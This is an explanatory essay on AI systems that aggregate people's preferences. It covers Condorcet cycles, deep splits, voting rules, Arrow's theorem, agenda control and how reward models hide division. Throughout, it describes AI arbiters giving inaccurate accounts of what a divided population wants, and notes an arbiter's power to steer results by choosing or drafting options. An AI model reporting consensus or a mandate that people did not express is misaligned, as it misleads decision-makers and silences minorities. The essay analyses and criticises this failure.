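# When AI arbiters report a consensus that a divided population does not have

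## What a false report of consensus is

An AI arbiter is an AI system that turns many people's preferences or opinions into one collective verdict, statement or recommendation. A council might use one to sum up the replies to a public consultation, or a company to work out what its staff want from a new office. An arbiter makes a false consensus report when it reports a majority view, an agreement, an accepted compromise or a mandate that the people's preferences do not support. Two invented towns show how this happens. The majorities in one contradict each other, and the residents of the other have split into two camps.

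### The empty site

A council owns an empty site and asks 100 residents to rank three uses for it.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | park | housing | clinic |
| 35 | housing | clinic | park |
| 25 | clinic | park | housing |

The table is a preference profile, which lists how each member of a population ranks the options, with identical rankings grouped in one row. The park has 40 first choices, more than either housing or the clinic, so an AI arbiter reading the table might report that "residents favour the park".

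We can now compare the uses two at a time. The park beats housing by 65 to 35, because the 40 residents in the top row and the 25 in the bottom row prefer it. Housing beats the clinic by 75 to 25, because only the residents in the bottom row prefer the clinic. But the clinic beats the park by 60 to 40, because the 35 residents in the middle row and the 25 in the bottom row prefer it.

An option has a pairwise majority over another if more than half of the people prefer it when they compare only those two. A Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century founder of voting theory, is an option that has a pairwise majority over every other option. The town's preferences for the site form a majority cycle: majorities prefer the park to housing, housing to the clinic, and the clinic to the park. Every option loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner. Each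 resident has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives the smallest example: three voters rank three candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, and every majority is two to one.

Schwartz points out in *Cycles and Social Choice* that any choice from a cycle is unstable under majority rule, because whatever the group picks, some of the voters have the power to replace it with something they prefer. If the council builds the park, 60 residents would rather have had the clinic, and if it builds the clinic, 75 would rather have had housing.

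So "residents favour the park" is false as a claim about what the majority wants. It is true if it means only that the park has the most first choices, but an arbiter can report that by saying that 40 of 100 residents put the park first. Readers can then see that 60 did not, which the shorter sentence leaves out.

The park's 65 to 35 win over housing is also a weak defense of the report because the other two options have wins of their own. Housing beats the clinic 75 to 25, and the clinic beats the park 60 to 40. Any of the three would look like the town's choice if its win were reported alone. The fact that some procedure returned "park" doesn't strengthen the defense, because most voting rules (procedures that turn a preference profile into a winner) name a winner even when there is a cycle.

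Even without a cycle, the candidate with the most first choices may not be the one a majority prefers. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 21 voters rank four candidates. Candidate A has the most first choices, with 8, but the other 13 voters all rank A last, so A loses to each rival head to head. Candidate C has only 6 first choices but beats each of the other three head to head. C is therefore the majority choice, but an arbiter that went by first choices would report A.

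### The cycle lane

A second council proposes a cycle lane on its high street. It can build the lane, run a one-year trial with temporary barriers, or scrap the plan. Of 100 residents, 52 rank building the lane first, the trial second, and scrapping the plan last. The other 48 rank the options in the reverse order.

This profile has no cycle. Building the lane beats both the trial and scrapping by 52 to 48, so it is a Condorcet winner, and it is also the first choice of more than half the town. An arbiter would be right to report a majority for building but wrong to report that residents agree on it, because 48 of the 100 like that outcome least. The town has a deep split, meaning that it has large camps with opposed first choices. A deep split can exist with or without a Condorcet winner, so a correct majority claim does little to support a claim of agreement.

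In this town, an AI arbiter is probably more likely to report that "residents back a trial". The trial is in the middle of every ranking and sounds moderate, so a system trained to find common ground could easily choose it. But the trial is nobody's first choice, and it loses to building by 52 to 48. Everyone might still accept it, but the rankings don't show whether they would.

### Four claims and what would make them true

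When an arbiter says "what people want", it can be making at least four different claims, and one can be true of a population while the others are false.

| Claim about option X | What must be true of the population | The empty site | The cycle lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: most people want X | More than half prefer X to each of the other options | False of every option | True of building |
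| Consensus: people agree on X | General agreement, with no large group still opposed | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Accepted compromise: people can live with X | Nearly everyone finds X acceptable, whatever they rank first | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mandate: people have told us to do X | Well over half hold a stable wish for X itself | False of every option | Not met: 52 is a bare majority |

The majority row uses the weaker of two common standards. The stricter one requires more than half of the people to rank X first. Any option that meets the stricter standard also meets the weaker one, so a majority claim that fails the table's standard fails both.

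Consensus is harder to define, and the definitions in use differ. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the agreement of a large fraction of a social group on a topic or course of action, without specifying how large. The definition used in international standardisation, reproduced in Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), requires general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", and a process that tries to reconcile conflicting arguments. It adds that consensus need not mean unanimity.

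The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, refuses on principle to vote, so it has thought more than most bodies about what consensus is. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Resnick (2014) holds that a group has consensus when its members are satisfied enough with a solution to have no specific objections left, even if they don't think it is the best one. Under an older IETF rule, 51% of a working group does not amount to even "rough consensus". Resnick goes further and denies that percentages can settle the matter. A hundred people in favour and five against might fall short if nobody has answered the five people's objections.

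This test works better for engineering disputes than for disputes over values. When an engineer objects that a protocol will fail under load, the group can examine the objection and perhaps answer it. A shopkeeper who values the parking spaces more than the cycle lane has not made a mistake that the other residents can correct. The standardisers' wording is more useful here, and 48 residents out of 100 are an important part of the concerned interests on any reading. Their rankings show only that they like building least, not that they would keep opposing it. But to report consensus, an arbiter needs grounds for thinking that they would drop their opposition, and this profile contains none.

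A claim of consensus is even harder to make when some people keep quiet. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, analysed 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. The share of groups that reached full consensus ranged from 24.0% to 57.0%, depending on how participation and final answers were scored. About a fifth of the participants had never posted anything. Shao also replayed the discussions with one AI agent for each participant, starting each agent from that person's answer before the discussion. In one matched comparison, the agent groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34.0 percentage points in the models' chat mode and 43.9 in their reasoning mode. The puzzle has a correct answer, so the result may not carry over to questions about parks and cycle lanes. Still, anyone who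 had used the simulation instead of asking the people would have greatly overestimated their agreement.

Rankings cannot show even that people accept a compromise, which is a weaker claim than consensus. In the cycle lane example, if every resident would accept anything except their last choice, then all 100 accept the trial, while 52 accept building and 48 accept scrapping. But if both camps think a year of plastic barriers would settle nothing, they may all find the trial unacceptable, even though each still prefers it to outright defeat. Every resident's ranking is the same in both cases. The number who accept the trial could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100, and further analysis of the rankings would not narrow that range.

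The missing information is approval data, a record of which options each person finds acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranking and approving are two related aspects of a voter's opinion, but they "cannot be derived from each other". Somebody therefore has to ask people what they approve of, and the wording matters. Resnick recommends "Can anyone not live with choice A?" over "Is everyone OK with choice A?", because the second question brings out everyone who merely prefers something else. He also describes two situations that look like acceptance from outside. In one, a minority that still thinks a proposal is deeply flawed runs out of energy and says "do what you want". In the other, two sides each drop their objection to the other's proposal, and both proposals go through with their faults intact. An arbiter that reads only the end of either discussion will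 interpret it as agreement.

The problem is worse when the arbiter writes prose. A group statement is a text that an AI system writes to express what a group has in common, usually in the first person plural. Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to write such statements. One example in their paper, drawn at random from cases with three opinions on a divisive question, concerns whether to lower speed limits on roads. One participant said yes, citing pollution, fuel and deaths. Another thought the limits were mostly fine. The third wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce some of the lower ones in built-up areas. The model's candidate statement opens with "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate", followed by a call for stricter enforcement and more education about fast driving. The statement includes the first participant's reasons but leaves out the conclusion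 that limits should be lowered.

Whether that is a false consensus report depends on how the statement is used. Participants in the study rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale, and those ratings are the evidence that could support a claim of acceptance. If someone takes the statement out of the study and publishes it as the group's view, no evidence accompanies its claim about what "we" think. Bakker and colleagues warned that people might present such a text as a unanimous view and use it to justify actions the group had not endorsed.

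The mandate is the most demanding of the four claims. *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (Dahl, 1988) examines it in the case of American presidents, who have long said that their election obliges the country to follow their policies. Drawing on the political scientist Stanley Kelley, Dahl explains that such a claim requires that voters sent a message about the policy itself, that the message reflects stable views, and that more than a bare majority agrees on it. An election alone shows only which candidate was the first choice of the largest group of voters. Those voters may have chosen the winner for reasons other than policy.

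Claims of an electoral mandate have often been false reports of consensus. On election night in 1980, Ronald Reagan's running mate announced several mandates based on 50.9% of the vote, but Kelley's survey evidence suggests that many Reagan voters mainly wanted to be rid of Jimmy Carter. Even a landslide doesn't establish a mandate. After the lopsided elections of 1964 and 1972, no more than 21% of survey respondents named any one of the winner's major policies as a reason to like him or his party. John F. Kennedy reportedly held that a margin of one vote would still be a mandate, but then "mandate" would mean no more than "majority", and the people who use the word plainly want it to mean more.

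Majority votes on separate proposals can also produce a package that no voter chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker in which 13 voters answer yes or no to three proposals. Each proposal fails by 7 votes to 6, so the combined result is to reject all three, but none of the 13 voted to reject all three. An arbiter could report each result correctly and still be wrong to say that the voters had endorsed the package.

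An arbiter could avoid all of these errors by always reporting division, but it would then misreport any town that does agree. Testers therefore need to measure two error rates. The false-consensus rate is the share of divided test populations for which an arbiter reports agreement or a majority choice. The missed-consensus rate is the share of test populations in real agreement that it reports as divided. Measuring either rate requires planted profiles, which are test populations whose preferences are set in advance so that the correct report is known. The two towns above could be used as planted profiles.

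### Recommending and reporting

An arbiter can still make a recommendation when people disagree. The council must do something with its site, and the arbiter can recommend the park because the neighbourhood has no green space, or because the park has the most first choices and the council wants a simple rule. A resident who dislikes either recommendation can argue with the reasons for it. If the residents had agreed beforehand to let first choices decide, the arbiter could also truthfully say that the park won under the agreed rule, whether or not there was a cycle.

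Unlike a recommendation, "Residents chose the park" is a claim about 100 people, and no argument about green space can make it true. It also changes who has to answer for the decision. A resident who objects to a recommendation is disagreeing with the council or its software, but one who objects to "what residents chose" seems to be disagreeing with the neighbours. Dahl similarly says that winning an election gives a president the authority to try to get policies adopted and to argue that they serve the public good, but no special privilege to say what the election meant. An AI arbiter has a weaker claim than a president to say what people chose, since nobody elected it.

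### Why nothing looks wrong

A more familiar failure than a false consensus report is incoherence, in which an arbiter contradicts itself. Asked to compare two uses of the site at a time, it might recommend the park over housing, housing over the clinic, and the clinic over the park, each time as its own judgment of the best use of the land. Anyone who sees all three answers can tell that something is wrong, even without knowing anything about the residents.

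Researchers can count such contradictions without knowing the right answer. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested AI judges that compared long answers to questions, and found cycle rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. This warning sign is becoming rarer, though. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that the more capable ones had fewer cycles in their own choices, with a correlation of −0.67 on a set of Quora questions.

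This can help or hurt an arbiter, because coherent answers can be inaccurate. In the town with the empty site, the correct answers to "which of these two do most residents prefer?" look contradictory because they form a cycle. Any ranking of the three uses must get at least one of those answers wrong. Ranking them park, housing, clinic overrides the 60 residents who prefer the clinic to the park, and each of the other five possible rankings also overrides a majority. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that something similar happens inside the models. Several orderings, each coherent by itself, may shape a model's choices and produce cycles when researchers pool the results.

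A false consensus report gives no such signal, because a sentence like "Residents favour the park" is consistent with itself and with the rest of a well-written summary. Asking the arbiter again may not help either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines factual errors that a model repeats every time it is asked the same question. The study sampled 15 further answers to each question. In larger models, these repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common, while errors that varied between samples were much rarer. One standard detector, which looks for disagreement among a model's answers, did well on the varying errors but no better than guessing on the repeated ones. The study covered trivia and science questions and open models that are now old, so it is only an analogy for reports about populations, but a check for inconsistency likewise cannot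 catch an arbiter that makes the same mistake every time.

A second arbiter might sometimes catch a false report of consensus. Tan and colleagues found that different models seldom repeat the same errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently erred, only 9.6% led the larger Llama3.1-70B to make the same errors consistently. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The figures are compatible because the 60% counts only cases where both models were wrong, but they suggest that agreement between two arbiters is weak evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "false consensus" for cases where several AI agents settle on a shared wrong conclusion. The failure in the two towns concerns agreement among people,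 and a single arbiter can produce it alone. To catch it, someone has to count the residents' own answers.

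## Theory of voting: when there is no majority will to report

There are many ways to count the residents' answers, so counting alone does not settle the matter. The table applies four voting rules to the 100 rankings for the empty site, where the majorities form a cycle.

| Voting rule | How it picks a winner | Result for the site |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first choices | Park, with 40 to housing's 35 and the clinic's 25 |
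| Instant runoff | The option with the fewest first choices drops out and its votes move to the next choice on each ballot, until one option has more than half | Park, which beats housing 65 to 35 after the clinic drops out |
| Borda count | 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second, 0 for a last | Housing, with 110 points to the park's 105 and the clinic's 85 |
| Schulze method | Compares chains of pairwise majorities | Park |

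Three of the four rules pick the park, but all four use the same 100 rankings, so their agreement is not independent support for it. However many rules pick the park, 60 residents still prefer the clinic to it. Housing, the Borda winner, also faces a majority against it, losing to the park by 65 to 35.

A voting rule can also pick the same winner for populations with quite different preferences. *Conquering the Multiverse* (Malanowski, 2024) gives an example from a standard handbook in which 11 voters rank Alice, Bob and Charlie. Bob wins under both plurality and Borda, although 6 of the 11 prefer Alice to Bob and 6 prefer Alice to Charlie, which makes Alice the Condorcet winner. If two more voters rank Charlie first, Alice second and Bob last, Bob still wins under plurality, but the majority preferences now form a cycle. Someone told only that Bob won cannot tell whether Alice would have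 beaten each rival head to head or whether no candidate would have.

*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) reconstructs Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House from the ballots. Under instant runoff, Nick Begich was eliminated first, and Mary Peltola then beat Sarah Palin by 91,277 votes to 86,044. Peltola won fairly under the agreed rule, but the same ballots show that more voters preferred Begich to Peltola, by about 88,000 to 79,000, and to Palin, by about 101,000 to 64,000. Peltola's final total was only 48.4% of the votes cast, because many ballots named neither finalist.

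### How the Schulze method works

Some voting rules always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, and differ only in how they handle a cycle. The most widely used is the Schulze method, which *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes. Its users include Debian, the Wikimedia Foundation and Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes group statements.

The method has four steps:

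1. For every pair of options, count how many voters prefer each one to the other. When everyone ranks every option, the strength of the link from X to Y can be the number who prefer X to Y.
2. Look for paths, which are chains of links leading from one option to another. A path is only as strong as its weakest link.
3. For every pair, find the strongest path in each direction.
4. Rank X above Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path back. An option that no other option outranks is a winner.

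The site has three links that represent majorities: park to housing (65), housing to clinic (75) and clinic to park (60).

| Pair | Strongest path from the first to the second | Strongest path back | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and housing | Direct: 65 | Through the clinic, with links of 75 and 60: strength 60 | Park |
| Park and clinic | Through housing, with links of 65 and 75: strength 65 | Direct: 60 | Park |
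| Housing and clinic | Direct: 75 | Through the park, with links of 60 and 65: strength 60 | Housing |

The park therefore comes first, housing second and the clinic last. The park ranks above the clinic, even though the clinic beats it head to head, because the park's indirect path through housing is stronger than the clinic's direct majority. With three options in a cycle, the method amounts to setting aside the smallest majority.

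Schulze reasons that a good rule should keep the number of "overruled" voters low. Choosing the park overrules 60 residents, while choosing housing would overrule 65 and choosing the clinic 75. That may justify building the park, but not reporting that residents prefer it, because the method selects the park by overruling a majority of 60.

### What Arrow proved

Perhaps a cleverer rule could avoid such results. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based on rankings can always do so once there are three or more options. In its usual modern form, the theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings into one collective ranking, and it sets four conditions:

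- The rule produces a complete, consistent collective ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two against each other. Theorists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

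No rule meets all four. The Borda count breaks the independence condition in the vote on the empty site. With the clinic on the list, housing beats the park by 110 points to 105. If the council takes the clinic off the list, the park beats housing by 65 to 35, although nobody has changed their mind about parks or housing.

The site also illustrates the main step of a common proof. A group is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree about a pair of options. The whole town is decisive, because the rule must respect unanimity. If the 65 residents who prefer the park to housing are decisive too, the collective ranking puts the park above housing. If the clinic ranks below the park, the 40 residents who put the park first have prevailed against the other 60. If the clinic ranks level with the park or higher, it is also above housing, so the 25 who put the clinic first have prevailed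 against the other 75. Either way, a smaller group has won alone. The unanimity and independence conditions extend that group's power from one pair of options to every pair. Repeating the step shrinks the decisive group until it is one person, a dictator.

People often read too much into Arrow's theorem. Arrow later said he had shown only that every voting system can work badly at times. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings, not to those that use ratings or approvals.

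For an AI arbiter, the most important assumption in Arrow's theorem is that the method must always produce a ranking. A council that must build something may be unable to drop this assumption, but an arbiter that only reports opinions can. Arrow's theorem therefore does not justify reporting a false consensus, because the arbiter can instead list the three pairwise majorities and state that they form a cycle. It then gives up only the requirement to rank in every case and can still respect unanimity, independence and the ban on dictators.

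### Whoever sets the options can set the result

Suppose the council holds two votes on how to use its site, first between two of the uses and then between the winner and the third. If the clinic enters last, it beats the park; if the park does, it beats housing; and if housing does, it beats the clinic. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose any of the three results, and a real majority will have voted for it in the final round.

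Richard McKelvey in 1976 and Norman Schofield in 1978 proved that an agenda setter's power can be far greater when the options are points in a space, such as all the ways to divide a budget. McKelvey assumed that each voter has an ideal point and prefers points closer to it, and Schofield allowed more general preferences. Both assumed that the space has at least two dimensions, that the agenda setter may propose any point, and that people vote honestly on two points at a time. In most such cases there is no Condorcet winner, and a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. This may not hold when voters' ideal points balance around a centre, but Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, call that highly unlikely in large national elections.

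A small budget shows how such a series works. Three neighbourhoods of equal size share 100 units of money, and each cares only about its own share. They start with 34, 33 and 33. A proposal to change this to 0, 50 and 50 wins, because the second and third neighbourhoods gain. A proposal of 1, 0 and 99 wins next, because the first and third gain. A proposal of 98, 1 and 1 then wins, because the first and second gain. After three votes, each won by two to one, the first neighbourhood has almost everything. This division would itself lose to the original by two to one, so the result depends on when the voting stops.

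The theorem shows that such a sequence of votes exists, but not that anyone will find it. Voters may also see where the votes are heading and refuse to cooperate. Still, an AI arbiter that writes the options and decides which ones to compare has much of the power the theorem describes. If it has read everyone's opinions, it may also be better able than a human chair to predict each vote.

An arbiter can change which option wins without anyone intending to manipulate the result. Suppose it drafts two versions of the park, one with a pond and one with a playground. Residents rank the two versions next to each other but are evenly divided over which is better. Under plurality, which the park had won, its 40 first choices split into 20 and 20, so housing now wins with 35. Under the Borda count, which housing had won, each park version now scores about 155 points against 145 for housing, so the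 park wins.

Schulze proves that his method resists this problem, since near-copies of an option don't change which kind of option wins. But no rule can select an option that the arbiter leaves out. If the arbiter never drafts the housing option, the clinic beats the park by 60 to 40 under all four rules. The arbiter could then accurately report that most residents prefer the clinic to the park, but not that the clinic is what most residents want, because 75 residents would rather have housing.

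### Riker, Mackie and the will of the people

The political scientist William Riker drew a radical conclusion from these theorems in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). He distinguished two views of what voting is for. On the populist view, an election reveals what the people want, and governments ought to do it. On the liberal view, an election only needs to let voters remove officials.

Riker argued that the populist view fails for two reasons. First, reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same preferences, and no rule is so clearly the best that its winner should count as the people's choice. Second, politicians can control the agenda, add options that split their opponents, or vote against their real preferences, and an observer who sees only the result cannot tell whether they did. Riker concluded that claims about the popular will are meaningless, because even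 if some results match what a majority wants, we don't know which ones.

One of Riker's examples was a 1956 bill in the US House of Representatives to fund school construction. Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker interpreted this as a cycle in which majorities preferred the amended bill to the original, the original to no bill, and no bill to the amended one. Opponents of any federal funding had supposedly voted for the amendment so that the bill would fail.

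In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie reexamined Riker's historical cases, including the Powell amendment, the Wilmot Proviso against slavery in new territories and the election of Abraham Lincoln in 1860, and argued that the evidence did not support the supposed cycles. In the Powell case, the original bill probably had no majority over the existing situation either. If so, passing no bill was the Condorcet winner, and the House got the outcome its majority preferred.

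Mackie also argued that people's preferences resemble one another much more than randomly generated rankings do, so cycles are rare and sensible voting rules usually agree. Riker's method is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can know what voters really prefer, because he had to work out their preferences to show that a vote concealed a cycle.

Riker's fallback position has a problem too. If election results are meaningless as a guide to what voters want, it is unclear why voting an official out should count as the voters' verdict on that official.

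Mackie's argument about how often cycles occur is stronger than Riker's, as the counts below show. Riker was right about the narrower claim that a winner's name alone cannot show that a majority wanted that winner. But an AI arbiter often has more information than the observer Riker had in mind. If it has everyone's rankings, it can count each pairwise majority and check for a Condorcet winner. It cannot learn from the rankings whether people answered honestly or would have preferred an option that was missing from the list.

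### How often majorities form a cycle

Calculating how often cycles should occur requires an assumption about how voters' rankings are distributed. The most common assumption, impartial culture, is that each voter picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. With three options and three voters, the chance of a cycle is then 5.6%, and it rises towards 8.8% as the number of voters grows. Impartial anonymous culture instead treats every possible tally of voters across the six rankings as equally likely, which gives 6.25% for a large electorate.

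More options make cycles more likely. In simulations of 25 voters under impartial culture, the share of elections without a Condorcet winner rose as follows:

| Number of options | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Condorcet winner | 8.4% | 16.6% | 24.2% | 35.7% | 47.5% |

Kim and Shin (2026), in *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates*, proved that under impartial culture, when the number of voters is odd and at least three, each added option makes a Condorcet winner less likely. With three or more options, each added pair of voters also makes one less likely.

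Real electorates have far fewer cycles. The largest recent counts are in *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) and *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation on Ranked-Choice Electoral Outcomes* (2023). *BallotRank* covers public elections and internet polls, while most of the elections in the 2023 paper filled several seats. Barbaro and Kurella derived rankings from national surveys in which voters rated parties or candidates from 0 to 10.

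| Source of the rankings | Number examined | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections (Todd and Volić) | 538 | 2, or 0.4% |
| Ranked-ballot elections, mostly for several seats (*Ballot Truncation*) | 1,171 | 13, or 1.1% |
| National election surveys in 59 countries (Barbaro and Kurella) | 253 | 1, which disappears when the survey is weighted |
| Internet polls (Todd and Volić) | 22,309 | About 26% |

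The exception in the surveys was Peru's 2011 presidential election. When Barbaro and Kurella weighted the data to correct for under-represented groups, the cycle vanished and Alejandro Toledo became the Condorcet winner in nearly all of their resampled data. They also checked every set of three parties or candidates within each election and found cycles in five of the 8,099 sets.

Cycles do occur in large electorates, though. Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported an early example in 2001, from a poll that asked Danish voters whom they preferred as prime minister. Barbaro and Kurella's review of earlier research lists only two national elections that probably had a cycle, Denmark's in 1994 and the US presidential election of 2016. Among local contests, *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) documents a cycle in which Hutchinson beat Resnick, Resnick beat Manigo,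 and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 48 votes out of more than 22,000. The paper identifies only one earlier American example, a 2021 council race in Minneapolis where voters could rank just three of the five candidates. That cycle might have disappeared if voters had ranked all five.

Cycles are rare in elections because voters' rankings share a structure. In the 1940s the economist Duncan Black showed that a cycle cannot occur if the options lie along a line, such as left to right, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Real voters don't fit this pattern perfectly, but an approximate fit is usually enough to prevent cycles. Barbaro and Kurella found that voters gave lower ratings to parties that seemed further from them on the left-right scale, and that few voters ranked a centrist party last.

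In a survey of 938 people on the 2017 Dutch election, for example, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Despite these small margins, a cycle would have required many more people to rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only about 50 people held that ranking, which puts the two ends of the political scale ahead of the middle.

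This structure may also explain why internet polls are so different. Many have few voters, so a handful of unusual rankings can tip a majority. Some of the polls without a Condorcet winner may also have ties instead of cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17% of its polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Extra voters have the opposite effect under impartial culture, where they make a Condorcet winner less likely. In real populations, a pattern that voters share tends to become clearer as more of them vote.

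### Cycles or deep splits

Deep splits are almost certainly a more common source of false consensus reports than cycles, although no study seems to have compared how often each occurs. One reason is that a cycle needs at least three options, so it cannot explain a false report about a yes-or-no question. Even with many options, a population of two unequal camps, each with its own fixed ranking, cannot produce a cycle, because the larger camp wins every comparison. In the town with the cycle lane, for example, 52 residents outvote 48 on everything. A cycle requires at least three different rankings, none of them held by a majority.

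Barbaro and Kurella found Condorcet winners almost everywhere in their survey data, but a Condorcet winner may be preferred to a rival by little more than half the population. In the 2013 German survey, the Christian Democrats were the Condorcet winner because 799 respondents preferred them to the Social Democrats and 772 preferred the reverse. An arbiter could truthfully report a majority in that sample, but it would be wrong to report that Germans agreed. A close contest does not prove a deep split, though, since supporters of one party may find the other tolerable.

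First-choice counts can miss the majority choice even when there is no cycle, and in real elections they often do. In the parliamentary elections under proportional representation that Barbaro and Kurella studied, the Condorcet winner was the largest party only 61% of the time. In the Netherlands in 2010, D66 was the Condorcet winner with about 7% of the vote. The Borda count did much better, and 93.4% of its winners across all the surveys were also Condorcet winners. A Borda winner in a national election is therefore good statistical evidence of a majority preference, but anyone who has the rankings can check for a Condorcet winner directly.

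A Condorcet winner may become less likely when an AI arbiter generates many options for a small group. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that for any fixed number of judges, three or more, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of options grows. Their proof covers random rankings and a model in which some options are more popular than others, provided the differences in popularity stay within limits. With three judges, the chance is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of options, so going from 10 options to 1,000 would cut it about tenfold.

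The proof still treats people's rankings as independent random draws, but people are unlikely to rank an arbiter's drafts that way. If the drafts range from cautious to bold on a single question, Black's result applies and there may be no cycles, however many drafts there are. Drafts that combine several issues are closer to the multidimensional case that McKelvey and Schofield described. Barbaro and Kurella needed three dimensions to describe voters' ratings in 49% of their elections and two in another 34%, yet they found almost no cycles. One likely reason is that voters were choosing among a few established parties rather than every possible combination of policies. That limit doesn't apply to an arbiter that can write any combination.

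An arbiter's designers should worry mainly about deep splits when a large public chooses among a few fixed options. When five people rank dozens of generated drafts, the designers should also check for cycles. If the drafts in a cycle differ only in wording, picking any one of them misrepresents the group very little. But if one draft proposes a park and another a clinic, a cycle means the group has no majority choice on the question it was asked to decide.

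## Theory of training: how a single score hides division

An AI system can combine people's preferences even when nobody has chosen a voting rule for it. Developers train most chatbots partly on comparisons made by people, usually called labellers, who see two answers to a question and mark the better one. The developers use many of these choices to build a reward model, which gives every answer a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers disagree, so the step that turns their choices into scores works as a voting rule.

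### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models link scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of zero predicts an even split, a difference of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) predicts that two thirds prefer A, and a difference of 1.10 predicts that 75% do. Conversely, if a share p of labellers prefer A, the scores must differ by log(p / (1 − p)).

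Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. A neural network computes each score from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared. The network usually has no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give that information a low score, although the poorer students depend on it.

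### Why scores cannot form a cycle

If the park scores higher than housing and housing scores higher than the clinic, the park must score higher than the clinic. No set of scores can therefore agree with all three majorities in the town with the empty site. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a version of this argument that also measures the conflict. Take any three answers and add up the score differences around the loop:

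(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

The score differences A − B, B − C and C − A always sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Suppose that two thirds of labellers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Fitting each majority requires a difference of log 2, so the three differences would have to sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. No scores can produce that sum, even with more data or a larger network. Fitting the majorities of 65, 75 and 60 for the empty site would also require a sum of about 2.1.

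### The empty site as training data

Suppose the 100 residents compare every pair of uses equally often, and a developer fits a reward model to their choices. The best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for housing, 0.07 for the park and −0.20 for the clinic.

| Comparison | Residents who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Park over housing | 65% | 48% |
| Housing over clinic | 75% | 58% |
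| Clinic over park | 60% | 43% |

Every prediction is about 17 points too low, and two of the three put the majority on the wrong side. The fit has spread the contradiction evenly around the loop, which makes the town appear to have mild and consistent preferences. A different town, where 48% actually preferred the park to housing and the other shares also matched the predictions, would produce the same scores, so the two towns can't be told apart from the scores alone.

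The scores put housing first, the park second and the clinic last, which is the Borda ranking from the previous section. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the scores always produce the Borda ranking. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. Housing wins 55% of its comparisons, the park 52.5% and the clinic 42.5%, which are their Borda totals of 110, 105 and 85 divided by the maximum of 200. An option with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as the Borda totals.

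The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. The last condition matters because, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out, a reward model that must be a linear function of an answer's features cannot reproduce the Borda count.

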